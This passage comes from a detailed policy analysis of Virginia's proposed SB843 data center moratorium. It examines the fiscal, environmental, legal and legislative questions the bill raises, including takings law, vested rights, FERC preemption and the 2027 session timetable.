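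Builders would probably struggle most from 2029 through early 2031. Many projects approved before the ban would be complete by then, and those approved after July 2030 would only be starting. The loss would extend beyond Northern Virginia because businesses elsewhere in the state supply construction materials.

### Loudoun's tax revenue

Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is about $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. Without the money, the county would have to raise other taxes sharply or cut services.

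JLARC looked at five localities with established data center markets and found that the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of each one's local revenue. Most of that money comes from taxes on real estate and business equipment, particularly computers.

SB843 would leave these taxes in place. Companies could also keep replacing old servers, which lose their taxable value quickly. Loudoun's revenue might well keep rising during the pause as approved buildings opened and filled up. A county that had based its budget on a steady supply of further buildings would have a problem later.

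There is a good case for finding that out now. Supervisor Juli Briskman already thinks the county relies too much on this revenue, and suitable land will eventually run out with or without SB843. Three years of slower growth would give the county time to adjust its budget while existing data centers still brought in revenue.

The bill would be harder on poorer counties that want their first data center. JLARC found that economically distressed localities could benefit from the tax revenue but often lack the power supply, large flat sites or nearby customers that data centers need. These localities may have a better chance of attracting data centers that train AI models, which don't need to be close to users. A statewide moratorium would block such projects for three years, even in a county whose residents supported them.

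Riley's complaint about a "top-down" ban is strongest here. Spanberger also says communities should decide, according to Fox 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban*. The Piedmont Environmental Council answers that a county doesn't bear all the consequences of its decision. It collects the taxes from a new campus, while customers across the utility's territory share the cost of the power lines. Both points are right. Local votes are a sensible way to handle noise but a poor way to decide how much demand the grid can take.

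### What does the sales tax exemption cost?

Since 2010, qualifying data centers and their tenants have bought servers, generators, cooling systems and other equipment without paying Virginia's sales tax. About 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption. It saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or about $12,500 for each of the 74,000 jobs JLARC estimated. The Piedmont Environmental Council puts the 2025 savings at $1.6 billion.

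Sowers reports that opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes that data centers generate. The $1.6 billion in exemptions exceeds Loudoun County's $1.3 billion in property tax revenue from data centers, but adding revenue from Prince William, Fairfax and other localities would narrow or close the gap. The stronger complaint is that the state gives up most of the sales tax while the property tax goes to the places that have data centers, so taxpayers in counties without them help pay for the exemption and get little back.

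The Chamber, in contrast, credits the industry with $5.34 billion in state and local tax revenue. That is 59 percent of the $9.1 billion it gives for the industry's economic output, which is implausibly high if both figures measure the same activity in the same year. The figures probably come from different studies or cover different things, so they can't be used to calculate the industry's net benefit.

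Ending the exemption would not bring in $1.6 billion a year either, because some companies would buy less equipment in Virginia or build elsewhere. Data center companies told JLARC that the exemption was an important factor in choosing a location, and most competing states offer one. The companies have an interest in saying so, but sales tax on billions of dollars of servers is large enough to affect the choice.

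Virginia's tax exemption for data center equipment is still in force and is due to expire in 2035. It doesn't appear in the reported clauses of SB843, so operating data centers could keep buying equipment tax-free throughout the moratorium.

JLARC's options for slowing the industry included letting the exemption expire and replacing it with a partial exemption until 2050, which would bring in more revenue while keeping some of the incentive. Companies consider their costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site, so a decision now to let the exemption lapse could discourage some projects well before 2035. Letting it lapse would be gentler than SB843, because a company that valued a Virginia location enough could still pay the tax and build, but it would also be much less certain to relieve the grid by 2030.

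### Water, noise, generators and power lines

For people who live near data centers, a pause would mainly prevent additional harm. It would do little about the buildings already there.

**Water.** Most data centers use about as much water as a large office building, or less, according to JLARC. A few use far more. Evaporative cooling systems can consume hundreds of millions of gallons a year. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation did not support a moratorium in the 2026 session, but has joined the campaign for one after a severe drought year. DEQ has been studying areas east of Interstate 95 where water is scarce, aiming to limit data centers that use evaporative cooling there. Such a limit would target the worst cases more precisely than a statewide moratorium, which would also stop new data centers that use little water.

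**Noise.** One-third of Virginia's data centers are near residential areas. Their low-frequency hum is rarely loud enough to break a noise ordinance, but some neighbors told JLARC that the constant sound affects their well-being. Most data centers get no noise complaints. The maximum civil penalty under an ordinary noise ordinance is $500, a trivial amount for a data center company. JLARC recommended putting sound limits in zoning ordinances and applying them to existing buildings, which SB843 would not require.

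**Generators.** Elena Schlossberg's group fears that more data centers will mean more diesel fumes from generators. JLARC found that the industry's generators produce less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and no more than 0.1 percent of the region's carbon monoxide and soot. Most operators reported two outages or fewer per site over two years, and nearly all lasted only a few hours. The emissions figures are regional, so someone living beside a hundred generators could have much worse air on a day when they are tested. Virginia's new law requiring cleaner generators should help at future sites.

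**Power lines.** The Piedmont Environmental Council says the industry's growth will require thousands of miles of new transmission lines and hundreds of substations. A critic quoted by Seltzer predicted that energy and water infrastructure would affect 100 times more land than the data centers themselves. That number depends on what counts as affected and on where the power comes from, since solar farms need much more land than gas plants. But the critic is right that the effects extend well beyond the data centers, since people who live many miles from one can still have a line built across their farm. SB843 would reduce the need for future lines.

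Three years may be longer than some counties need to deal with these local problems. Loudoun expects to finish its current round of data center rules in 2027, according to w.media, so they could be ready around the time the moratorium begins. Fluvanna County started its own pause in September 2025 while it considered zoning changes. Counties that have never dealt with a data center could use the extra time, but the main reason for a pause as long as Perry's is the need for power plants and transmission lines.

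### A rush before July 2027

If developers think SB843 might pass, they have a strong reason to get their approvals before it takes effect.

The rush would probably be greatest for by-right projects, because local staff can't refuse or delay a site plan that meets the rules. But a board can take its time on a rezoning it dislikes.

A developer would also need its state permits by July 1 to be safe, so DEQ could receive many generator applications in spring 2027, some for buildings applicants don't expect to start for years. Staff would have less time to review each application at a time when the public wanted closer attention.

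Owners whose sites were fully approved in time to be exempt from SB843 would benefit from the pause. For three years, their sites would be among the few places in Virginia where a company could build a new data center, so they could charge more for them. Existing operators would benefit too, because they could raise rents with less fear of new competitors.

The rush would increase electricity use less than the number of approvals might suggest, because developers at the back of Dominion's queue would still have to wait for power after their site plans were approved. But the approvals would remain after 2030 and make it harder for the state to steer data centers toward places with more capacity.

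Lawmakers could discourage the rush by stopping approvals for applications filed after a date early in the session, much as Loudoun set a cutoff date in its 2025 zoning change. In SB843, such a provision would have to take effect before July 1 to work.

### Would the projects go to other states?

During a pause, some developers would probably build in other states, and the effect on Virginians would depend on which ones. Maryland, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia share the PJM grid with Virginia. If a 150 MW data center went to Ohio instead of Loudoun, PJM would still need enough power plants to serve it, and the added demand could raise the capacity price that Virginia's utilities pay.

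Virginia would avoid the local substation, the generators and probably some transmission lines, but it would lose the construction work and the property tax. A household in Loudoun could easily end up worse off, because it would still pay part of the increase in its power bill while its county missed out on the tax revenue. A household in southwest Virginia that receives none of that revenue would lose less.

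A move to Georgia or Texas, which are outside PJM, would relieve its grid more than a move to another PJM state. The savings from the moratorium depend partly on where the data centers go instead, which Virginia can't control. The estimate of $3 to $7 a month assumes that none of the blocked demand reappears elsewhere in PJM.

But other places are also moving to restrict data centers. In Maryland, Montgomery County paused new applications for six months in June 2026, and its council then considered extending the pause to 18 months and limiting the size of data centers. Frederick and Baltimore counties adopted similar pauses, while Prince George's County chose a two-year moratorium, according to Venable. Pennsylvania state senator Katie Muth said in February that she would propose a three-year statewide moratorium, but she had not introduced the bill by mid-May, S&P Global (2026) reported.

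By August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The law firm estimates that these local measures have blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects, but that figure doesn't show how many projects moved to other states as a result. New York's statewide pause is too recent to show whether such a pause drives projects elsewhere.

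Whether a company would leave Virginia also depends on what it uses its data centers for. Companies that train AI models would find it easiest to leave because they can often do that work far from their users. Cloud companies whose services constantly exchange data with other buildings in Loudoun have more reason to stay. Some of those cloud companies would wait until 2030 or fit more computers into their existing buildings, and either way, Virginia's grid would eventually have to supply the power.

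## Could the moratorium survive a court challenge?

SB843 is still a bill, so no court has ruled on it. If it became law, its ban on local approvals would probably survive, because localities get their power to approve development from the General Assembly. Some developers with earlier approvals might win the right to continue, and a few might win compensation. The ban on grid connections is more vulnerable to a challenge, because federal regulators control part of the system that large data centers connect to.

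### Why local pauses are on weaker ground

In January 1974, Fairfax County's board cited "unprecedented and rapid growth" and stopped accepting applications for rezonings, special exceptions, site plans and preliminary subdivision plats (early drawings that divide land into lots). The moratorium was due to last almost 18 months while the county rewrote its comprehensive plan and zoning ordinance. County officials rejected plans from landowners whose zoning already allowed what they wanted to build, and the landowners sued.

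The landowners won in *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (1975), where the Supreme Court of Virginia held that the county had no power to freeze site plans and preliminary plats. Under the Dillon Rule, the county needed a grant of power from the state, and no state law allowed such a freeze. State law instead required local officials to act promptly on these applications. The Dillon Rule still applies, and Kamptner cites Virginia Supreme Court decisions from 2011 and 2019 that restate it.

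SB843 would not have this problem, because the General Assembly can change the powers it grants. The court in *Horne* described approving a site plan that meets the rules as a ministerial act, which a court can order officials to perform. That duty comes from state law, so a later state law can suspend it. The court also wrote that revising the balance between property rights and public welfare was "peculiarly a function of the General Assembly," though "subject to constitutional restraints." This passage helps SB843 but doesn't settle whether a particular state moratorium is constitutional.

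The court in *Horne* struck down only the freeze on site plans and preliminary plats. It assumed, without deciding, that the freeze on rezonings was valid, because that part of the ordinance was not in dispute. Lawyers often describe the ruling more broadly than the opinion supports. Bean, Kinney & Korman's *The recurring quixotic quest for zoning moratoria in Northern Virginia* says that zoning moratoria are illegal in the state. Leo Rogers, Loudoun's county attorney, gave his board similar advice in July 2026, according to Venable, but allowed for narrow exceptions, such as Virginia Beach's delay of building permits during a water crisis.

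A local pause on rezonings therefore has a better chance in court than a pause on site plans. A county already has up to 12 months to decide a rezoning, so a delay as short as Chesapeake's eight months might not break any deadline. Rogers warned that a pause in Loudoun probably could not cover applications that staff approve without a board vote. That limit follows from *Horne*, and it means a local pause would not stop by-right projects, although SB843 would.

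Fairfax had defended its freeze as a way to stop landowners from rushing in applications before the new rules were ready. But the evidence at trial showed that filings of site plans and preliminary plats had not risen significantly by January 1974, though the possibility of a freeze had been public since February 1973. Developers could use similar evidence to argue that SB843 is unnecessary, but it would probably not be enough, because courts ordinarily ask only whether legislators had a rational reason for a law that regulates business and land use. Concern about the electricity supply would easily qualify.

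### Which approvals create vested rights?

Section 15.2-2307 of the Code of Virginia protects an owner who has relied on a local approval. To have a vested right to a land use, the owner must:

- have a "significant affirmative governmental act," still in effect, that allows a specific project;
- have relied on it in good faith;
- have taken on extensive obligations or spent substantial money in diligently pursuing the project.

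The qualifying acts include a rezoning for a specific use or density, a special exception with conditions, and an approved final site plan. An approved preliminary plan counts if the developer diligently seeks final approval. So does a zoning administrator's written decision that a specific use is allowed, once nobody can appeal or change it. Neither a pending application nor by-right zoning alone is on the list.

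Virginia's vested rights statute protects those rights against later amendments to a zoning ordinance, but SB843 would be a state law. The statute also bars reading "this article," which covers zoning, as permission to impair vested rights. HB1515 would have put its moratorium in a different article of the same chapter. If SB843's moratorium goes there too, the state could argue that this restriction does not apply to it. The General Assembly can also override its own earlier statutes, as long as it respects the state and federal constitutions.

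Developers can fairly reply that Virginia recognized vested rights before this statute. In *Board of Supervisors v. Medical Structures* (1972), the state supreme court held that later legislation could not take away a permitted use from a developer that had a special use permit, had filed a site plan and pursued it diligently, and had spent substantial money in good faith. Under Virginia's general rules for interpreting statutes, courts also presume that a new act does not affect existing rights. A judge could use that presumption to read SB843 narrowly instead of striking it down.

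The likely results under these rules are:

| What the developer has on July 1, 2027 | Right to the land use | Right to missing state permits or a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| A pending rezoning or site plan application | Probably none | Probably none |
| By-right zoning, but no decision on a specific project | Probably none | Probably none |
| A rezoning for a specific data center, and heavy spending on it | Probably, but the state could argue that the site plan must wait until 2030 | Probably none |
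| An approved final site plan, and heavy spending on the project | Strong claim, including to a building permit | Probably none |

The last column is the weak point for developers. A county can promise that an owner may use land for a data center, but not that DEQ will allow the generators' emissions, so a vested right to the building doesn't include a right to an air permit. A developer whose building is up but who has no generator permit would have to rely on the constitution or persuade lawmakers to exempt projects under construction.

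Developers could also base a challenge on their contracts with Dominion. Article I, Section 11 of Virginia's constitution bars the General Assembly from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts," and a developer may have signed an electric service agreement years before the moratorium. But both sides signed knowing that the state heavily regulates electric service, so a court would probably accept a temporary restriction that serves a public purpose.

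Loudoun's grandfathered projects would have less protection than their owners may expect. The county's resolution exempts them only from the county's new special exception requirement, and a county cannot exempt anyone from a state moratorium. A grandfathered project that changes substantially needs the board's approval, which the board could not give during the moratorium. A developer with an approved site plan might have to build the original design or wait until 2030.

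Some developers will give up before a court rules. Oldham County, Kentucky, adopted an indefinite moratorium without the exemption for pending construction permit applications that an earlier draft had included. A company that had already applied for land use permits for a 100 MW facility then dropped the project, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

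### Would the state owe landowners compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. If a rule permanently removes all economically beneficial use of the land, courts normally find a taking without weighing other factors. Otherwise they apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

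The closest US Supreme Court case is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A regional agency had stopped almost all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The owners argued that a temporary ban on all use was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. Land still has value during a temporary ban because the owner can build on it later, so the Court would not treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property.

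SB843's moratorium would last 36 months, only four months longer than the Tahoe moratorium. It would also block one use of the land, while the Tahoe owners could build almost nothing. Owners of industrial land could still build warehouses, and owners of farmland could keep farming. A claim that SB843 is automatically a taking would therefore probably fail.

The owners in *Tahoe-Sierra* did not ask the Supreme Court to apply the *Penn Central* test, so the decision does not mean that a government can impose any 32-month pause without owing compensation. The majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism." It accepted the longer period partly because the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed the time to finish its plan. Since SB843's reported clauses require no plan, a landowner could ask why the state needs three years. The state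 would have an answer if the bill required it to complete a plan by a deadline.

Suppose a tract is worth $60 million to a developer that can start building immediately. If the moratorium takes effect and the developer expects to be able to build the same project three years later, the tract is now worth about $47.6 million at a discount rate of 8 percent a year, a loss of 21 percent. In *Penn Central*, the Court said that a fall in value cannot establish a taking by itself, and cited a zoning law that had caused a 75 percent loss. Most owners of undeveloped land would probably lose under the *Penn Central* test.

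The owner of a finished building without generator permits has a much better claim. It has already spent most of its money, it may owe interest on loans, and a data center is expensive to convert to another use. The state could reply that the building keeps its value after 2030 and that nobody is entitled to a permit before an agency issues it. The state could also argue that the owner could have known about the bill, but only if the owner committed its money after October 13, 2026.

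Article I, Section 11 of Virginia's constitution may protect property owners more than the federal constitution does. It calls the right to private property "fundamental" and requires compensation for private property that the government has "damaged or taken." In 2012, voters added lost profits to the compensation owners can receive, and those could be very large for a data center.

But Virginia courts have held that an owner has no right to compensation just because a valid regulation lowers the land's value. The 2012 amendment mainly limited eminent domain, and SB843 would not acquire any property. Most owners would therefore probably receive no compensation under the state constitution either, though how it would apply to the finished building is much less certain.

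An owner who won a takings case would normally receive money, but the moratorium would stay in force for everyone else. A few such claims could be expensive for the state, which is a good reason to exempt buildings already under construction.

### Does federal law protect grid connections?

Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and power plants. If a state law regulates something Congress assigned to FERC, or conflicts with a FERC rule, federal law prevails.

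In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the US Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that guaranteed a new gas plant a different price for its capacity than PJM's auction price, because only FERC could regulate that wholesale price. SB843 would reduce demand in the same auction, but it sets no wholesale price. Zoning decisions and factory closures also change demand, and neither requires FERC's permission.

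Grid connections are a harder legal question because large data centers often connect directly to transmission lines. FERC has historically avoided regulating how customers connect. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked it to start, arguing that FERC has authority over large customers' direct connections to interstate transmission.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM and the five other regional grid operators under its authority to justify or revise their rules for large customers, but it expressly declined to claim new authority over those customers' connections to the grid. The orders cover customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that connect to lines above 69 kilovolts, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. They address how grid operators study these customers' requests, what service they offer and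 who pays for upgrades. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the orders did not intrude on states' authority to choose power sources, dictate where customers connect or regulate retail sales.

This helps the legal case for SB843. If a state can decide where a data center connects, it can probably also bar new ones from connecting for three years, though that is an inference and Swett was not discussing moratoriums. The ban on permits for private power plants looks even safer. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* reports that FERC, in an order on data centers located beside power plants in PJM, affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over where generators go.

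FERC sided with the states again on October 9, four days before Perry released the bill. It rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

On November 16, PJM and other grid operators filed proposals with FERC to change how large customers connect to the grid. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This proposal does not directly conflict with SB843, because PJM could study a Virginia data center during the moratorium even if the county could not approve its site plan.

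If FERC's rules required Dominion to provide transmission service to a data center and SB843 forbade it, the federal rule would prevail. Such a conflict is much more likely if SB843 binds utilities than if it only stops state agencies from giving approvals. A court could strike out the conflicting part and keep the rest, because Virginia law generally treats the parts of a statute as separable. That ruling would do little for most projects, since a company with no site plan has nothing to connect. It would matter most to a developer whose building was finished and waiting for power.

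Texas's pause on new grid connections is a weak precedent for Virginia because FERC's ordinary authority covers Virginia's grid but not most of the Texas grid. FERC has also warned that it may take more control. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that if states did not act quickly on their own rules for large customers, "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced," White & Case reported.

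FERC addressed each of its June orders to a grid operator it already regulates instead of writing one broad national rule. Willkie Farr & Gallagher expects this choice to make the orders more likely to survive state challenges, though it expects their immediate effect on data centers to be limited (*FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads*, 2026).

Congress could change the law more directly. *S. 4559* (2026), which U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in May, would require FERC to issue a final rule on connecting large customers to the transmission system. Depending on its wording, the rule could narrow what Virginia may block.

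The other federal measures threaten SB843 less. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* describes a House bill on ratepayer protection that cleared committee in July and a voluntary pledge in which large data center operators promise to supply or buy all the energy they use. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a national moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Neither firm lists a federal law in force that stops states from pausing data center approvals.

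## Where does the bill stand, and what would it take to pass?

As of December 6, 2026, SB843 has two patrons, Perry and Roem. Perry released the draft on October 13, and Thompson reported two days later that she had filed it for the 2027 session. No committee has heard or amended the bill, and no legislator has voted on it. No report names the committee that will consider it or a delegate who has filed a matching bill in the House.

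A matching House bill would help SB843 pass, because both chambers could start work in January. In 2026 the House worked on HB153 while the Senate worked on Roem's SB94, so each chamber already knew the subject when the other's bill arrived.

To become law, SB843 must pass the Senate and the House in the same form, then avoid or survive a veto by a governor who opposes a statewide ban. This must all happen in 2027. A committee can carry a bill over from an even-year session to the next odd-year session, as one did with HB1515, but not from an odd-year session to the next session, because voters elect a new House in between. If SB843 fails, supporters will need a new bill in 2028.

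### The 2027 timetable

Virginia's constitution sets regular sessions in odd-numbered years at 30 days, but lawmakers customarily extend them to 46. The dates below are estimates, except for the opening day and the start of the moratorium. They assume that lawmakers will extend the session again and space the deadlines as they did in 2023 and 2025.

| Step | Date in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Session opens | January 13 |
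| Crossover, the last day for each chamber to finish its own bills | About February 9 |
| Session adjourns | About February 27 |
| Governor's deadline to act on bills | About March 29 |
| Reconvened session on vetoes and the governor's amendments | About April 7 |
| Moratorium begins | July 1 |

Perry and Roem would therefore have about four weeks to get SB843 through the Senate. A prefiled bill formally enters the process on opening day. For example, Roem prefiled SB94 on December 31, 2025, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 94* (2026) lists it as offered on January 14 and referred to the Committee on Local Government.

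SB843 could go to the same committee, since it would restrict what localities may approve, or to Commerce and Labor, which handles bills on electric utilities. Whichever committee receives the bill may first ask a subcommittee to review it. If the committee votes to report the bill, it goes to the full Senate or to a second committee.

The second committee would probably be Finance and Appropriations, which reviews bills that affect the state's money. Virginia now taxes the electricity that data centers use, so a moratorium would eventually slow the growth of revenue from that tax. The committee would have good reason to ask for an estimate of the effect before the floor vote.

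To pass the Senate, SB843 needs a majority of the senators voting, and that majority must include at least 16 of the chamber's 40 members. After crossover, the bill would go through a House committee, possibly a subcommittee, and a floor vote. If the House changed the bill, the Senate could accept the changes or ask for a conference committee to negotiate one text, which both chambers would have to approve before adjournment.

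An immediate pause, which Elena Schlossberg's group wants, would be much harder to pass. A new law can take effect before July 1 only as an emergency act, which needs approval from four-fifths of the members voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, that would be 32 senators and 80 delegates.

### How could the bill die without a recorded vote?

Virginia's constitution requires a recorded vote to pass a bill but not to stop one, so a committee chair can block SB843 by leaving it off the agenda until the deadline passes. When Seltzer reviewed the 2026 session, committees had either carried over to the next session or not acted on about half of the more than 60 data center bills.

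A committee or subcommittee can also stop a bill by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted, as the House did when it postponed HB1515. A committee can also combine several moratorium proposals, merging SB843 into another bill. Perry could abandon the bill if the committee greatly weakened it, as she did with SB960 in 2025.

It can be hard to tell whether a bill was defeated or carried over. MultiState described all 46 data center bills that did not reach the governor in 2026 as carrying over to 2027, but the Virginia Conservation Network lists several as defeated, including Perry's SB339 and its House companion, HB658.

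Legislators may have more reason than usual to avoid a recorded vote on SB843 because all 100 House seats and all 40 Senate seats are up for election in November 2027. Voting against the moratorium could anger residents who are fighting a data center project, and voting for it could anger construction unions and businesses. If the bill dies in committee, most members won't have to vote on it.

### What could a substitute change?

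A committee can replace a bill's entire text with a substitute on the same subject while keeping its number and patron. For example, SB94 began as a short rule about industrial zoning. The Virginia General Assembly text shows that by February 11, 2026, the Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee had proposed a substitute that added site assessments for facilities with high energy use and moved the law to a different part of the state code. SB843 could change just as much between January and March.

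The committee could shorten the pause. New York's S.9144 proposed a moratorium of at least three years, according to DLA Piper, but the legislature passed a one-year pause in a different bill. A one-year version of SB843 would end on July 1, 2028. That might be long enough for counties to rewrite noise rules, but the state could build very few power plants or transmission lines in that time.

It could also add a size threshold. With a minimum of 25 MW, SB843 would cover the same large facilities as Governor Spanberger's plan to end by-right approval. With a minimum of 100 MW, as in Vermont's bill, a company could still build a 90 MW data center, or several side by side unless SB843 counted their combined capacity.

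The committee could also replace the ban with a study. Bills in other states combine a ban with a study. The Vermont Legislature's *S.205* (2026) would direct the state's Public Utility Commission to investigate how AI data centers would affect Vermont and what rules would suit them best, and to report to four legislative committees by January 15, 2027. According to The Pitch's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, the bill would also ban new projects through July 2030, giving lawmakers more than three years to act on the findings before the ban ended.

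A similar requirement would greatly improve SB843, whose reported clauses do not order a plan. Without the moratorium, the study would be much less useful, because localities and agencies could keep approving data centers while the researchers worked. But a study alone would probably be the easiest version to pass, because it would cost developers little and let legislators tell voters they had responded.

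House leaders have already shown some preference for this approach. In June 2026, Speaker Don Scott and Appropriations Committee chair Luke Torian proposed a budget that replaced environmental standards for data centers with a commission, according to WTOP News' *New House budget strips environmental standards for data centers in Va* (2026). They called the budget a "compromise package" and urged the Senate to accept it.

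### Do the Democrats have the votes?

Democrats control both chambers. They have a 64–36 majority in the House after gaining 13 seats in November 2025, and they won 21 of the Senate's 40 seats in 2023. If every legislator voted and all Republicans opposed SB843, the bill could lose 13 Democrats in the House and still pass. In the Senate it could lose only one, and Lieutenant Governor Ghazala Hashmi, a Democrat, would then have to break a 20–20 tie in its favor.

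The margin is small enough that a single absence could matter. Senator L. Louise Lucas, the Senate's president pro tempore, has faced federal corruption charges since October. An indictment doesn't remove a senator from office, but if she or any other Democrat missed the vote, the bill would fail if every Republican and one remaining Democrat voted against it.

Democratic leaders have not put a moratorium on their agenda. On November 10, four weeks after Perry released SB843, Spanberger and the Democratic leaders of both chambers presented their joint priorities for 2027. The data center proposals that Schmidt and Heckt list come largely from the governor's September plan and do not include a moratorium.

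Newsroom America's *Spanberger, Democratic Leaders Preview 'Moving Virginia Forward' Agenda* (2026) quotes Spanberger as saying, "Virginia Democrats are united to Move Virginia Forward." On data centers, they agree mainly on measures that would let approvals continue, but the governor plans to announce more of the agenda around the state.

Speaker Scott and Senate Majority Leader Scott Surovell both took part in the event. Neither they nor the chairs of the committees most likely to hear SB843 have a reported position on it. The moratorium is not on the list of shared priorities. That doesn't mean the leaders oppose it, but leaders usually put more effort into passing the bills on their list, so Perry and Roem will probably have to find the votes themselves.

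### What do past votes show?

Neither chamber of Virginia's legislature has held a recorded vote on a data center moratorium. The closest evidence is the 2026 votes on other data center limits, which suggest that the House may be harder for Perry to win than the Senate, despite the House's large Democratic majority.

The Senate unanimously passed Perry's SB339, on transmission costs, and voted 23–16 for SB619, which would require state certificates for very large data centers. House subcommittees stopped both bills. The chambers also disagreed about the sales tax exemption for data centers. The Senate wanted to repeal it, while the House wanted to keep it for companies that met environmental conditions, according to MultiState. The dispute delayed the state budget until June 22, when lawmakers kept the exemption and added the electricity tax. The issue had "sharply divided" the state's Democratic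 leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

The vote on SB619 is the best guide to how the Senate might vote on SB843, because SB619 would have let a state agency refuse a data center over its effects on the grid and on electric bills. The same 23 votes would be enough to pass SB843 in the Senate. But SB619 would have allowed projects that met its conditions, and a senator could easily support that while opposing a three-year ban on all new projects.

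SB94 is a weaker guide. It passed 21–18 with the industrial zoning rule and 29–10 after negotiators removed that rule. The second vote shows broad support for noise studies. If anything, the difference between the votes shows that a bill can quickly lose support when it limits where companies may build.

Some Republicans might vote for a moratorium. A few voted for SB619, and Republican senator Richard Stuart sponsored SB960 with Perry in 2025. Republicans in other states have proposed moratoriums. Speaker Scott has invited Republicans to work on the Democratic agenda, saying that concern about the cost of living crosses party lines. But some Republicans could object to SB843 because they want localities to control land use, the reason Governor Youngkin gave for opposing state rules.

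The election could help or hurt the bill. Hundreds of people came to the Richmond rally in October, and candidates in districts with unpopular projects will hear from them. The moratorium would start four months before election day, when many builders would still be working on projects approved earlier, so legislators who voted for it could campaign before most of the job losses appeared. The new legislature could shorten or repeal the moratorium in January 2028, six months after it began, if the governor agreed.

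### What could the governor do?

If SB843 passed both chambers, Spanberger could sign it, veto it, propose amendments, or let it become law without her signature. Most bills reach the governor near the end of the session, so she would probably have until about March 29 to decide. If the bill arrived at least seven days before adjournment, she would have only seven days.

To override a veto, supporters would need two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 27 senators and 67 delegates with full attendance. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need six Republican senators and three Republican delegates. An override is therefore unlikely unless Republicans become much more supportive of a moratorium than the 2026 votes suggest.

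The governor's power to propose amendments may matter more. She could recommend a shorter pause, an exemption for projects under construction or a 25 MW threshold. If a majority in each chamber accepted all her amendments, the amended bill would become law without her signature.

If the legislature rejected the governor's amendments, it could still enact the original bill with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Otherwise, the original bill would return to her, and she could sign or veto it after the reconvened session, when legislators could no longer override her. Perry's supporters might have to choose in April between a weaker moratorium and a final veto.

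Spanberger has not publicly promised to veto SB843. In July, before the bill existed, she described banning data centers as walking away from negotiations. She could more easily reconcile that position with a temporary pause that had a clear plan and exemptions than with the bill as reported. A veto would be politically difficult because Democratic legislators who had voted for the bill would face voters seven months later.

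### What has happened in other states?

Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, and the legislature did not override her. Mills is a Democrat and her party controlled both chambers, so sharing a party with the legislature does not guarantee a governor's support. The economic stakes were different from Virginia's, because Maine has a very small data center industry, while Spanberger would be deciding whether to pause growth in the largest market in the world.

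New York got further with a narrower measure. The moratorium in S.9144 would have lasted until state agencies issued new regulations, according to Troutman (2026). The one-year bill that passed instead would have paused approvals by only one state agency. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for the largest projects for up to a year.

New York's pause is encouraging for supporters of some kind of pause in Virginia, but it is weaker evidence that SB843 itself could pass. As reported, Perry's bill would impose a longer pause than New York's, would also stop local approvals, and has no size threshold. New York is also using its pause to write new standards. If Virginia lawmakers followed New York's example, they would probably shorten SB843's moratorium and require the state to write new rules.

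Maryland's statewide bill stalled, but several counties there adopted their own pauses in 2026. Venable explains that Maryland counties have home-rule authority, under which state law gives them broader powers to govern themselves than Virginia counties have under the Dillon Rule. In Virginia, the legal doubts about local pauses make the failure of a statewide bill a bigger setback for its supporters.

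Michigan Republicans have proposed pauses in both chambers. State representative Jennifer Wortz introduced House Bills 5594 through 5596, which would halt state and local permitting of new data centers and keep any from opening until April 1, 2027, according to WLEN's *Data center moratorium introduced in Michigan*. Wortz said rural areas were facing several large proposals at once and communities needed time to evaluate them.

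Senators Jim Runestad and Ruth Johnson introduced a similar pair of bills, SB1018 and SB1019, on June 4, 2026. MichiganVotes' *2026 Senate Bill 1018* (2026) shows that SB1018 was referred to the Committee on Government Operations. No later action on either the House or Senate package has been reported. Bills that have not passed die when Michigan's two-year legislative term ends at the end of December. Even if one passed before then, the pause would last less than four months.

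The Michigan bills are much shorter than SB843, but they would prohibit a new data center from operating even if it already had all its permits. SB843, as reported, would let it open. Michigan's SB1018 also provides for civil sanctions, while the reported clauses of SB843 contain no fines.

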